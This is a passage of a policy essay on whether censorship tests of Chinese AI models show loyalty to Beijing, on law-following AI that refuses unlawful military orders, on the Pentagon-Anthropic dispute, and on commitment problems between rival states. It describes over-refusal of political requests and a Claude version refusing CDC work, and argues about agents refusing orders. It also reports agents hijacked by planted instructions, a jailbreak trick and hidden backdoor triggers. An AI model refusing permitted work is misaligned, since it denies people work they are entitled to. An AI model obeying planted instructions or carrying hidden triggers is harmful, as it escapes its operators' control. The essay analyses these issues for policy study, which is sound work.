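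## Why do Western governments read Chinese models' censorship as a threat?

Outsiders can rarely find out whom a rival's military AI obeys, but anyone can ask a Chinese chatbot about Tiananmen Square. China requires public AI services to follow the Communist Party's line on politics, so foreigners can use their answers to judge roughly how well a developer has aligned its model with the state. American and European agencies have tested models this way and publicly described the results as a danger. This is the clearest case so far of governments treating evidence that a rival's AI is aligned with its own government as bad news.

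Tests of censorship don't measure intent alignment. A model that repeats the party's position on Taiwan has learned to give certain answers, but that doesn't show it would try to do what Beijing wants in a cyber operation or any other situation its training never covered.

### How CAISI scores a model

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives AI models a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of Communist Party talking points that a model agrees with when asked about China. According to CNAS, the test has 190 questions, on subjects ranging from Tiananmen to China's invasion of Vietnam in the 1970s. CAISI ran the models on its own computers, so the scores reflect the weights and not any filter in a company's app.

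| Model | Released | Score in English | Score in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 0.9% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 15.9% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 5% | 12% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 7% | about 26% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 1.4 and 3.6 per cent. CAISI added questions to its test set before it tested Kimi, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, so Kimi's scores are not directly comparable with the others in the table. On the expanded set, Kimi was about as censored in Chinese as R1-0528, and hardly censored in Spanish and Arabic.

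CNAS concludes from these results that each new generation of Chinese models is more aligned with party ideology. The jump from R1 to R1-0528 supports this, and the China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, also found the newer model much more likely to recite slogans. But V3.1 came out three months later and scored less than half as high in Chinese, according to figures in TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Kimi comes from a different company, so its score isn't evidence of a trend at DeepSeek.

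DeepSeek's models are still not neutral. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on requests for help with political claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of the benign requests but only 18 per cent of those critical of China, the largest gap of any model. Ten of the 19 had a gap of less than 10 percentage points.

Kimi keeps closest to the party line in Chinese, which suggests that Moonshot did not build it to persuade Americans. A model built for that purpose would presumably be most partisan in English. However, *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots and found almost no difference between Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. One likely reason is that chatbot apps add their own filters. DeepSeek's official app, for example, can interrupt or overwrite an answer on a sensitive topic whatever the underlying model produced.

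### What the European tests found

In *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service describes asking DeepSeek about matters that concern Estonia. About 80 per cent of its answer on Russia's attack on Ukraine consisted of Chinese talking points, although the question did not mention China. DeepSeek said it could not answer whether Russia had committed crimes in Bucha, where Ukrainians found many dead civilians after Russian troops withdrew. In an answer about the Donbas region, it referred to the Chinese government as "we". The service calls DeepSeek a threat because it leaves out information vital to Estonia's security, and infers that Beijing wants to spread a distorted view of the world in the West.

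The transcripts are good evidence of what an Estonian user might read but weaker evidence of what Beijing wants. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a follow-up by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, put the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories to four Chinese models. On sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. It made no difference whether the country was friendly or hostile to China. This suggests that the messaging isn't a campaign against Estonia, which would have little need to include answers about Pakistan.

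CEIAS attributes the pattern to China's licensing rules. Before launching a public service, a developer must submit a test set of 2,000 questions, and its model must either refuse or stay within approved limits on at least 90 per cent of them. The model must also refuse no more than 5 per cent of harmless questions. A developer worried about its licence might well train a model to evade questions about human rights in any country. CEIAS's percentages are rough because it asked each question only once, used Claude to score the answers, and reached the models through a service whose hosts may add instructions.

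Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, found that Chinese models refused many more of 145 political questions than foreign ones did, but warned that their comparison could not prove that regulation was the cause. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) used a more controlled method, changing one detail of a request and keeping the rest the same. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China than when it was a foreign or fictional country. They also refused more often when a request involved mobilising people, even peacefully and in support of the government. This pattern fits domestic censorship driven by fear of crowds better than it fits foreign propaganda, since a foreign propagandist would welcome a rally in favour of Beijing.

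Censorship designed for domestic use can still affect foreigners. In *Guided Intelligence*, a study funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including foreign products built on Chinese models. They found none completely free of "information guidance", the Chinese Communist Party's term for steering opinion by choosing what to tell people as well as what to withhold. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, researchers got Alibaba's Qwen to reveal its reasoning, which included a rule to keep answers on China "positive and constructive" but to stay neutral about the United States.

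The Swedish-funded study is qualitative, so it shows that guidance exists in these models but not how often users encounter it. But it also quotes Chinese officials and scholars who have ambitions abroad. In 2018 Gao Wen, an AI scientist who had just briefed the party's Politburo, wrote in the *People's Daily* that whoever opened up new areas of AI would "command greater discourse power on the international stage." China may therefore welcome the effect of its rules on people in other countries, even if it wrote those rules to control its own citizens.

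### Does the censorship survive copying?

Foreign developers can build on a Chinese model by fine-tuning it (training a copy of its weights further) or distilling it (training a different model on its answers). Colville and colleagues found that guidance often survived in products built on Chinese models, but a July 2026 test of distillation had a different result.

Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a small model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's model claimed that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the small model answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that did not mention it,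 and found that the censorship had not carried over to the small model.

The result comes from a single pair of models, and CTGT did not establish why the censorship disappeared. CTGT designed the small model for financial reasoning, so the model may have learned little about politics from DeepSeek. Even so, the result counts against the idea that party ideology spreads to every model that learns from a Chinese one.

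Fine-tuning can also weaken censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes versions of DeepSeek R1 that developers made by retraining the model on factual answers or editing its weights. These versions refuse fewer political questions and mostly kept their other abilities. But removing refusals may leave subtler slants in place. Colville and colleagues report that "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek still gave guided answers.

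Results even differ between hosts. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1 differed from a group of mostly Western models on Chinese topics, but that the version hosted by Amazon did not. CNAS cites research in which another DeepSeek model kept to the party line when hosted on Microsoft's cloud. A government that wants to know what its citizens are reading would need to test the products they use, because knowing which model a product is built on is not enough.

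### How Washington turned scores into policy

In September 2025, CAISI published its first results, which found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted."

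In *Red Lines*, published in June 2026, CNAS calls CAISI's two reports the strongest evidence that developers embed party ideology in their models. It mainly recommends more testing. It wants the Commerce Department to publish an assessment of each major Chinese model, including a censorship test, within 72 hours of release, and Congress to give CAISI at least $10–20 million a year for the work. It also wants cloud companies to disclose how they tested the Chinese models they host, and the national laboratories to set up a classified programme that attacks Chinese models to find their weaknesses.

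These measures are mild for a report that describes a "serious and growing threat", and CNAS acknowledges that the threat calls for more aggressive ones, such as tighter export controls. The report's author, Daniel Remler, went further in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Just Security, 2026), where he opposed an outright ban on Chinese models but urged the United States to "go on offense" against the companies that make them.

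Congress has been blunter. In April 2025 a House committee described DeepSeek as a "digital enforcer of the CCP" (Taipei Times, 2025). In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two committees published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese models, including Airbnb and DoorDash (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that a company that adopts an AI model also brings in the influence of its developers, and that increasingly "those developers answer to Beijing."

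The chairmen's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, requiring a list of the AI components in a product, and funding an American alternative (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The bans would apply to a model because of where it comes from, so they would cover even a Chinese model that scored zero on CAISI's censorship test.

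### Propaganda, sabotage, dependence and obedience

CNAS and the chairmen run together several reasons to fear Chinese models, and censorship tests support some of these far better than others.

The tests bear most directly on the worry about propaganda. They show that some Chinese models give slanted answers, including to people who did not ask about China. But the tests do not measure whether readers believe those answers. Someone who asks about Australia and gets praise for the Communist Party's leadership may switch to another chatbot.

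The fear of hidden sabotage rests on different evidence. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek R1 wrote insecure code about 19 per cent of the time, and that severe flaws became up to 50 per cent more likely when a prompt mentioned something politically sensitive, such as that the code was for use in Tibet. This is disturbing because it means political training can affect work that has nothing to do with politics. But it doesn't look much like deliberate sabotage, since a saboteur would gain more from flaws in an American defence contractor's code than from flaws in a program for Tibet. CNAS acknowledges that some of these behaviours may have emerged unintentionally from the training data.

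Officials also fear deliberate back doors, though Albergotti reports no solid evidence of any. Finding none in ordinary tests is only mildly reassuring, because a model can be trained to behave normally until it encounters a hidden trigger, as Anthropic showed in a 2024 experiment. China's intelligence services may not need a back door, because Chinese companies must report software vulnerabilities to the government before disclosing them publicly. The state may therefore learn of a model's accidental weaknesses before its foreign users do.

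Dependence would be a problem even if Chinese models were neutral. A large company or ministry that has built its systems around one model may need years to replace it. The House chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who recommend combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", and say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Such a restriction could stop foreigners from getting new versions, but the weights they had already downloaded would keep working, so China has less leverage than a supplier of gas or spare parts. China's AI exports may also be less centrally planned than the chairmen suggest, since Stanford HAI, a university institute, finds that a wide range of companies with different commercial strategies drives Chinese open-weight AI.

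Finally, Western governments worry that censorship shows developers obey the state. It proves that they follow a published rule on which their business depends, and CNAS argues from this and from Chinese law that they would follow other orders too. A 2017 law requires every organisation to assist national intelligence work, and CNAS says no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse the party.

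The models differ more than one would expect if every company were carrying out the same detailed orders. On the ten most sensitive topics in the CEIAS tests, Kimi inserted official messaging into 83 per cent of its Mandarin answers and Qwen into only about 14 per cent. On Taiwan, however, 81 per cent of all four models' answers showed significant censorship, even when the question was about food. Companies seem to follow the party closely where it cares most and to have some choice elsewhere. This fits CNAS's argument fairly well, because the party would care most about being obeyed in a war over Taiwan.

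### Would a censored model fight for Beijing?

Even a company completely loyal to the party may release a model that does not serve it. If an American bank downloads Qwen, the model takes its instructions from the bank and has no channel for receiving them from Beijing. Its answers about Taiwan may still reflect the party's views, as an employee's might, while it does the bank's accounts.

Washington criticises DeepSeek's models for serving the party, but also for obeying almost anybody, and some of CAISI's findings on the second point make the models look less than loyal. When CAISI placed malicious instructions in material that AI agents were reading, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow them than agents based on leading American models. An army would not want an agent that the enemy could redirect with a planted email. DeepSeek's model also complied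 with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

A model's censorship is also a poor guide to its maker's military ties. Zhipu's GLM-5 was among the least censored models in CEIAS's English-language tests, with official messaging in 8 per cent of its answers on the most sensitive topics. Yet Zhipu is one of the companies that most worry Washington. It earns much of its revenue from state-owned companies, the United States restricts exports to it, and the House chairmen devote an annex to Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force.

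Tests of military advice are a little more relevant to which government a model favors. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* found that DeepSeek-V3 tended to recommend escalation in foreign policy scenarios. But in the later study by Jensen and colleagues, Chinese models were at both extremes on nuclear escalation. A tendency to recommend escalation also doesn't show which government a model favors, because the model could recommend force to Washington as readily as to Beijing.

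A better test would apply the method of *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* to cyber work. Researchers could ask an agent to repair a power company's network, telling it in half the trials that the company was in Taiwan and in the other half that it was in Chile. They could also ask it to find flaws in otherwise identical systems belonging to a Chinese ministry and a Brazilian one. If the agent did worse work for Taiwan or held back against China, that would be evidence of loyalty in a conflict. The CrowdStrike finding hints that something like this could happen with code. If the agent worked equally well in every trial, a defence planner could learn very little from its opinions about Tiananmen.

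Zhipu's later models provide a small test of whether better control reassures a rival. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which uses the company's newer name, found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model and that it refused most openly malicious cyber requests. Both results were much better than those CAISI had reported for DeepSeek. Four months later, the House chairmen singled out Zhipu's newest model as a danger because it could build complete cyberattacks by itself. As the thesis predicts, better control had not reassured them. But the models had also become much better at hacking, GLM-5.2 still helped develop attacks when a request did not sound malicious, and anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards. Any of these could explain the chairmen's concern.

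### The same reasoning about American models

Some American models also refuse to criticise Xi Jinping, so such refusals do not by themselves show loyalty to Beijing. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes tests by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick each refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Across ten models, most of them American, refusals to produce political criticism averaged 34 per cent for countries that restrict speech and 14 per cent for freer ones.

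A study in *Nature*, which Osmonbekov also covers, suggests how this could happen without any order from Beijing. The researchers found state-controlled Chinese media in a public dataset that developers use for training. After they trained an older Meta model on 6,400 examples of state-scripted news, its answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time. They also asked Claude Opus the same political questions in Chinese and English, and the Chinese answers were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 88 per cent of cases. Neither study found that Beijing had deliberately manipulated American models. Chinese developers differ in that the law requires them to censor, but the results show that slanted answers alone cannot establish who controls a model.

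American models have political leanings too. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe nearly 4,000 political figures and found that how favorably a model described them varied with the region it came from. CAISI's score would miss American leanings because it counts agreement with Beijing's talking points but not Washington's.

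CNAS reports that Chinese military commentators argued in 2023 that Western AI learns from data full of Western political values and could subtly influence its users. A 2013 party directive had already told officials to guard against "universal values" and "Western constitutional democracy". CNAS treats this worry as a symptom of the party's anxiety about ideas it cannot control. Yet CNAS makes a similar complaint about Chinese models, which it says are replacing the "liberal defaults" of American platforms with party concepts. The answers that pass Beijing's licensing test are close to being the ones that fail CAISI's censorship test.

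The US government, unlike China's, does not make developers pass a political examination before they launch a chatbot, and an American company can criticise its government or take it to court, as Anthropic has. But a Chinese planner who judged American AI by its opinions would still conclude that it served the American state. American officials make the same mistake when they treat a censored answer as proof of military loyalty. In both countries, procurement contracts, legal powers and the consequences for companies that refuse government demands are better evidence of whether the state can direct its AI.

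## Would an AI that refuses its government's unlawful orders reassure adversaries?

If the cyber command's agent refused to black out a neighbour's capital because the order was illegal, the neighbour would have less reason to fear the agent's obedience. Evidence that the agent worked as designed would then help the neighbour judge what the government could do with it. How much this would reassure the neighbour depends on which orders the law forbids and whether a government would tolerate an AI that refused some of its orders.

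### Loyal within the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that AI agents in high-stakes work, especially government work, should be loyal to their principals but refuse to break the law for them. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when that serves its principal, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid getting caught. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) also argues that an agent should be loyal except where an action would break the law.

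O'Keefe and colleagues are mainly worried about governments abusing power at home. In one of their stories, set in 2032, a president facing a tough re-election race secretly orders a team of military cyber agents to assassinate the opposing candidate. If the agents were AI henchmen, they would look for a way to do it.

The proposal leaves open exactly which laws should bind the AI. O'Keefe and colleagues think the core of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers wrongs people can sue over, matter much more than niche rules. *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier version of the idea, required only that the AI comply with "some defined set" of human rules. Designers could therefore include the laws of war or leave them out.

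O'Keefe and colleagues expect the AI to read the law much as a lawyer would, whereas older proposals had programmers translate a few rules into code. The AI would find the laws that apply to an order, reason about them, keep track of changes and consult human lawyers in hard cases. O'Keefe and colleagues have not settled how sure the AI must be that an act is illegal before it refuses, and they are open to letting it take some legal risks.

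An agent that refuses an illegal order only declines to carry it out. It doesn't have to warn the target, tell a newspaper or stop its commanders from asking someone else. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to use an agent in government should first have to show that it follows the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that an agent should follow the law even when instructed not to.

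The AI's reason for obeying the law would matter a great deal to foreigners. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) distinguishes an AI that complies to avoid penalties from one that accepts the law as a standard for its own conduct, and so complies even when nobody can punish it. Because nobody can reliably punish a great power for attacking its neighbours, an AI that only feared penalties would give those neighbours little protection.

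### Which law protects a foreign state?

O'Keefe and colleagues assume for simplicity that everything in their stories happens under American jurisdiction, and the president's intended victim is an American senator. American law gives a foreign government much less protection. It allows intelligence agencies to spy abroad, presidents to impose sanctions, and Congress to declare war. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico.

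Chinese law offers Taiwan even less protection. The Anti-Secession Law of 2005 requires the state to use "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or the possibilities for peaceful unification are exhausted. A Chinese military AI that followed Chinese law perfectly might still help invade Taiwan.

Governments can also change their own rules. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, points out that Congress has not legislated on how the military may use AI. The Pentagon's limits on autonomous weapons are its own policy, which it could change. An AI that had refused an order under the old policy might then have to obey it.

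International law is a better fit, because it exists partly to protect states from one another. The United Nations Charter bans the threat or use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. But enforcement is weak, particularly against the council's five permanent members, who can veto its decisions. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law, partly by laying mines in Nicaraguan waters. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it then vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply.

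An AI that followed the Charter would have one advantage over any court, because it would refuse before the attack took place. But it would need a way to decide what the Charter means in a particular case. If it accepted its government's legal advice, such as the argument that the air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities", it would seldom refuse anything the government badly wanted. If it reached its own conclusions, it might refuse to fight a war that the elected government considered lawful and necessary.

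### Three orders

The table shows how an American military agent might respond to three orders, depending on which law it followed.

| Order | American law | International law |
|---|---|---|
| Kill a rival's civilians deliberately | Refuse | Refuse |
| Break into a rival's power grid in peacetime | Obey, if the right officials authorised it | Disputed for the break-in; probably refuse to cause a damaging blackout |
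| Blockade a rival's ports | Probably obey, though Congress may have to approve | Refuse if the blockade is an act of aggression; obey if it is lawful self-defence |

The strike on civilians is the easiest case. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the assassination in their story would be murder under military law and would break the laws of war because it targets a civilian. The order would be unlawful even if the president were immune from prosecution for giving it.

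But the laws of war allow an attack on a military target even if it will kill civilians, as long as the expected harm to them is not excessive compared with the military advantage. An AI that obeys these laws could also act on a false belief, such as the one that apparently led to the strike on the school in Minab.

American law would rarely stop an attack on a foreign power grid. The main federal law against hacking exempts authorised intelligence work, and Congress has affirmed that the defence secretary may conduct secret military operations in cyberspace. International law contains no general ban on spying, and governments disagree about whether breaking into a foreign network violates the other state's sovereignty. France has said it can, while Britain has denied that sovereignty creates a separate rule for cyber operations. A blackout that killed hospital patients would be much easier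 to call an illegal use of force than a break-in alone.

The agent would also have to guess the purpose of a break-in. Spies and saboteurs both start by gaining access to the network, so the agent might let its commanders install everything they needed for an attack and object only when they ordered the blackout. The intrusion would alarm the neighbour long before then.

To judge the blockade, the agent would have to decide who started the war. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes blockading another state's ports. But a state defending itself may impose a blockade if it announces the blockade, enforces it impartially and does not aim to starve civilians. John F. Kennedy called his 1962 blockade of Cuba a "quarantine" because a blockade would have been an act of war, and he obtained the support of the Organization of American States. Lawyers still disagree about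 whether it was legal, so it isn't clear what a law-following AI in the American navy should have done.

Domestic law therefore protects a rival best against massacres. It offers much less protection against blackouts and blockades, which a government is more likely to use when it wants to coerce a rival without starting an all-out war.

### What Petrov and Arkhipov did

People who want machines to leave room for independent judgement often cite two Soviet officers. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

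Petrov had no authority to launch anything, although popular accounts say he saved the world. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no one person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because the decision required confirmation from several systems. Petrov said he had been far from certain that the alarm was false. It is unclear what his superiors would have done if he had reported it as a real attack, particularly once the ground radars failed to detect any missiles.

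Vasili Arkhipov was a senior officer travelling aboard the submarine B-59 on 27 October 1962, during the American quarantine of Cuba. American ships dropped small explosive charges to make the submarine surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. According to Orlov, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky.

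Other veterans have questioned Orlov's story. In his own 1997 account, Arkhipov placed the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired near it. The popular claim that three officers had to agree to a launch, and that Arkhipov alone voted against it, is also uncertain.

Even if the well-known versions of their stories are true, neither Petrov nor Arkhipov refused an order because it was unlawful. Petrov distrusted a sensor's warning of an attack. Arkhipov restrained a captain who was about to use a nuclear weapon without Moscow's permission, so he was arguably defending the chain of command. An intent-aligned AI might have done the same in both cases, since Moscow did not want a nuclear war over a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds or a misunderstanding at sea.

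A law-following AI might have done worse than Petrov. If it had believed the satellite warning, it could have concluded that retaliating was lawful self-defence. The two men's actions are a good argument for AI that questions its evidence, and for keeping more than one person involved in a decision to use nuclear weapons. They are a much weaker argument that an AI would be safer for an adversary if it judged whether its orders were legal.

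### "All lawful purposes"

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic offers some evidence of whether a government will accept limits on how it uses AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail, based partly on government records.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its policy for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. So a foreign government that feared a cyberattack on its power grid would have gained nothing from Anthropic's refusal.

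An adversary might have taken some comfort from the ban on using Claude for autonomous warfare, since its own soldiers could be the targets. But Anthropic defended this ban largely by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough. A more reliable Claude would weaken that argument, so progress on alignment could remove one of the few restrictions that protected foreigners.

On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to the court's account, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

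Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the same time.

Hegseth had demanded access to Claude "for every LAWFUL purpose". An AI that refused only unlawful orders would meet that demand as worded and be more permissive than Anthropic's contract. But Hegseth also objected to anyone outside the government having a say in military decisions. He would probably raise the same objection to an AI that decided for itself whether his orders were legal.

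The dispute was over limits in Anthropic's contract, not over Claude refusing orders. Anthropic could not enforce those limits technically or see how the Pentagon was using the model. In one recorded case of actual refusals, a commercial version of Claude turned down some requests in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, so both treated the refusals as a fault rather than a safeguard.

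The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's response. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The court found no evidence that Anthropic could alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was using it, and said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026)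 reports that the majority also noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

This reasoning could also apply to a company that trained its AI to refuse illegal orders, if the Pentagon disagreed with the AI about what was illegal. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk being declared a security threat too. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

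The government acted less consistently than Hegseth's statements suggest. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while the restrictions were in force. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally labelled the company a risk, one of his senior officials emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." By April, the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, according to news reports that the court cites.

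Washington seems willing to accept some limits on a model it values highly. But this is one dispute between one government and one company, and personal hostility may have made it worse. A Chinese planner who took comfort from Anthropic's refusal would also see that the Pentagon quickly turned to another supplier.

### Human control first

Microsoft has proposed a different approach in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires the company's models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training, but it wants a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft fits Microsoft AI head Mustafa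 Suleyman's earlier aim of building superintelligence that stays subordinate and controllable, described in Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*.

A rival would benefit from some of this. An agent that always stops when told to is less likely to keep attacking after a ceasefire, and one that fails rather than break its rules is less likely to spread into networks it was supposed to leave alone. But if the cyber command set the rules and wanted a blackout in the rival country, an agent could cause one while following Microsoft's main principle perfectly.

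An agent can refuse to attack a hospital and still let its operators switch it off. But refusal and human control conflict when the operators want to retrain the agent to attack. If human control comes first, the agent accepts the retraining, so its refusals last only as long as the government wants them to. Whether a government could prove that it would leave the refusals in place is a separate problem.

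### Does refusing make an AI harder to control?

A general would object that an AI that judges its orders is harder to control than one that obeys. At a hearing in the Anthropic case, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

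The general's concern is reasonable, because even a small error rate could cause many mistaken refusals. Suppose an army gives its agents 10,000 orders, of which ten are unlawful. If the agents catch nine of the ten but also refuse 1 per cent of the lawful orders, they will refuse about 109 orders, 100 of them lawful. If they refuse only one lawful order in 10,000, nine out of ten refusals will be correct. Commanders are unlikely to accept a law-following AI until it is very good at recognising lawful orders.

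An enemy could also exploit the refusals. It might forge records that list a command post as a hospital, or move real patients into the command post. Human officers face the same tricks, but once a forgery fooled one copy of an AI agent, the enemy could use it against every copy at once.

Supporters of law-following AI can reply that refusing a few kinds of order is very different from acting on one's own judgement in general. Designers could list the forbidden acts in advance and test the agent on them. They could also require it to refuse openly, take no further action and accept being shut down. Such an agent would be less useful for some purposes, but its government would know which ones before a war began.

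Armies already expect something similar of human soldiers. American soldiers may generally assume that an order is lawful, but they must not obey one that is obviously criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. This duty hasn't made the army uncontrollable, partly because it covers only clear cases and doesn't give soldiers a general right to reject a policy or a war they consider illegal.

A similarly narrow rule for AI would cover the deliberate strike on civilians, but probably not the blockade or the attack on the power grid, where even lawyers disagree. The commanders could give the refused task to people or to a model with fewer restrictions. That would still delay them and might create witnesses, which would give the target some protection.

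In the earlier formula for expected loss, a neighbour facing the reliable agent put the chance of losing control at 5 per cent and the chance of coercion at 50 per cent, for an expected loss of 33.5. Suppose, again for illustration, that a narrow rule cuts the chance of coercion only to 48 per cent, while a broad rule that also covers blackouts and blockades cuts it to 25 per cent.

| Agent | Expected loss if the risk of losing control stays at 5% | Risk of losing control that would cancel the benefit |
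|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | 33.5 | – |
| Refuses obvious crimes | 32.4 | About 7% |
| Also refuses blackouts and blockades | 19.3 | About 22% |

The narrow rule helps the neighbour so little that even a small increase in the risk of losing control would cancel the benefit. The broad rule would be worth having for the neighbour even if it made the agent considerably harder to control. But the agent's own government is least likely to accept the broad rule, because it would prevent some of the main uses the government might want the agent for.

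## Could an aligned AI bind its government to a promise?

An agent that refuses to carry out blackouts or blockades protects a neighbour only while the cyber command leaves those refusals in place. Its government could promise to keep them, but it may break that promise once it is strong enough. Some researchers hope that the AI could make such promises believable. If engineers can make an agent reliably follow its government's wishes, perhaps they can also make it follow a rule that the government later regrets.

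### Why a rising state's promises are hard to believe

States can go to war even when they understand each other perfectly. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon imagines two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Yet neither can trust the other to keep the peace. People who deal with each other repeatedly often cooperate because a cheat can expect punishment next time, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate. A state that trusts a rival with superintelligence might also be unable to retaliate if the rival breaks its promise.

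Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. A weak state may have to appease a stronger rival, partly by promising concessions in later years. If it then becomes much stronger, it has no reason to keep those promises, and Powell concludes that it "is certain to want to renege". The rival foresees this and fights while it still has the advantage.

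Suppose states A and B share benefits worth 100 this year and 100 next year, and A is about to acquire a powerful AI that obeys it. If B attacks now, it has a 70 per cent chance of winning and keeping everything, but the war destroys a fifth of the benefits in both years. Attacking is worth 70 per cent of 160 to B, or 112. If B waits, its chance of winning a war next year falls to 10 per cent. Fighting would then be worth only 8 to B, so A would have no reason to offer B more than 8. Even if A hands over all 100 this year, B ends up with 108, so it does better by attacking now.

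Both states would prefer a deal that gave B 130 and A 70 over the two years to fighting the war, from which A can expect only 48. But the deal requires A to hand over 30 next year, when 8 would be enough to keep the peace, and B cannot force A to hand over the full 30. If the AI shifted power less, leaving B at least a 15 per cent chance of winning next year, A could secure peace without asking B to trust a promise.

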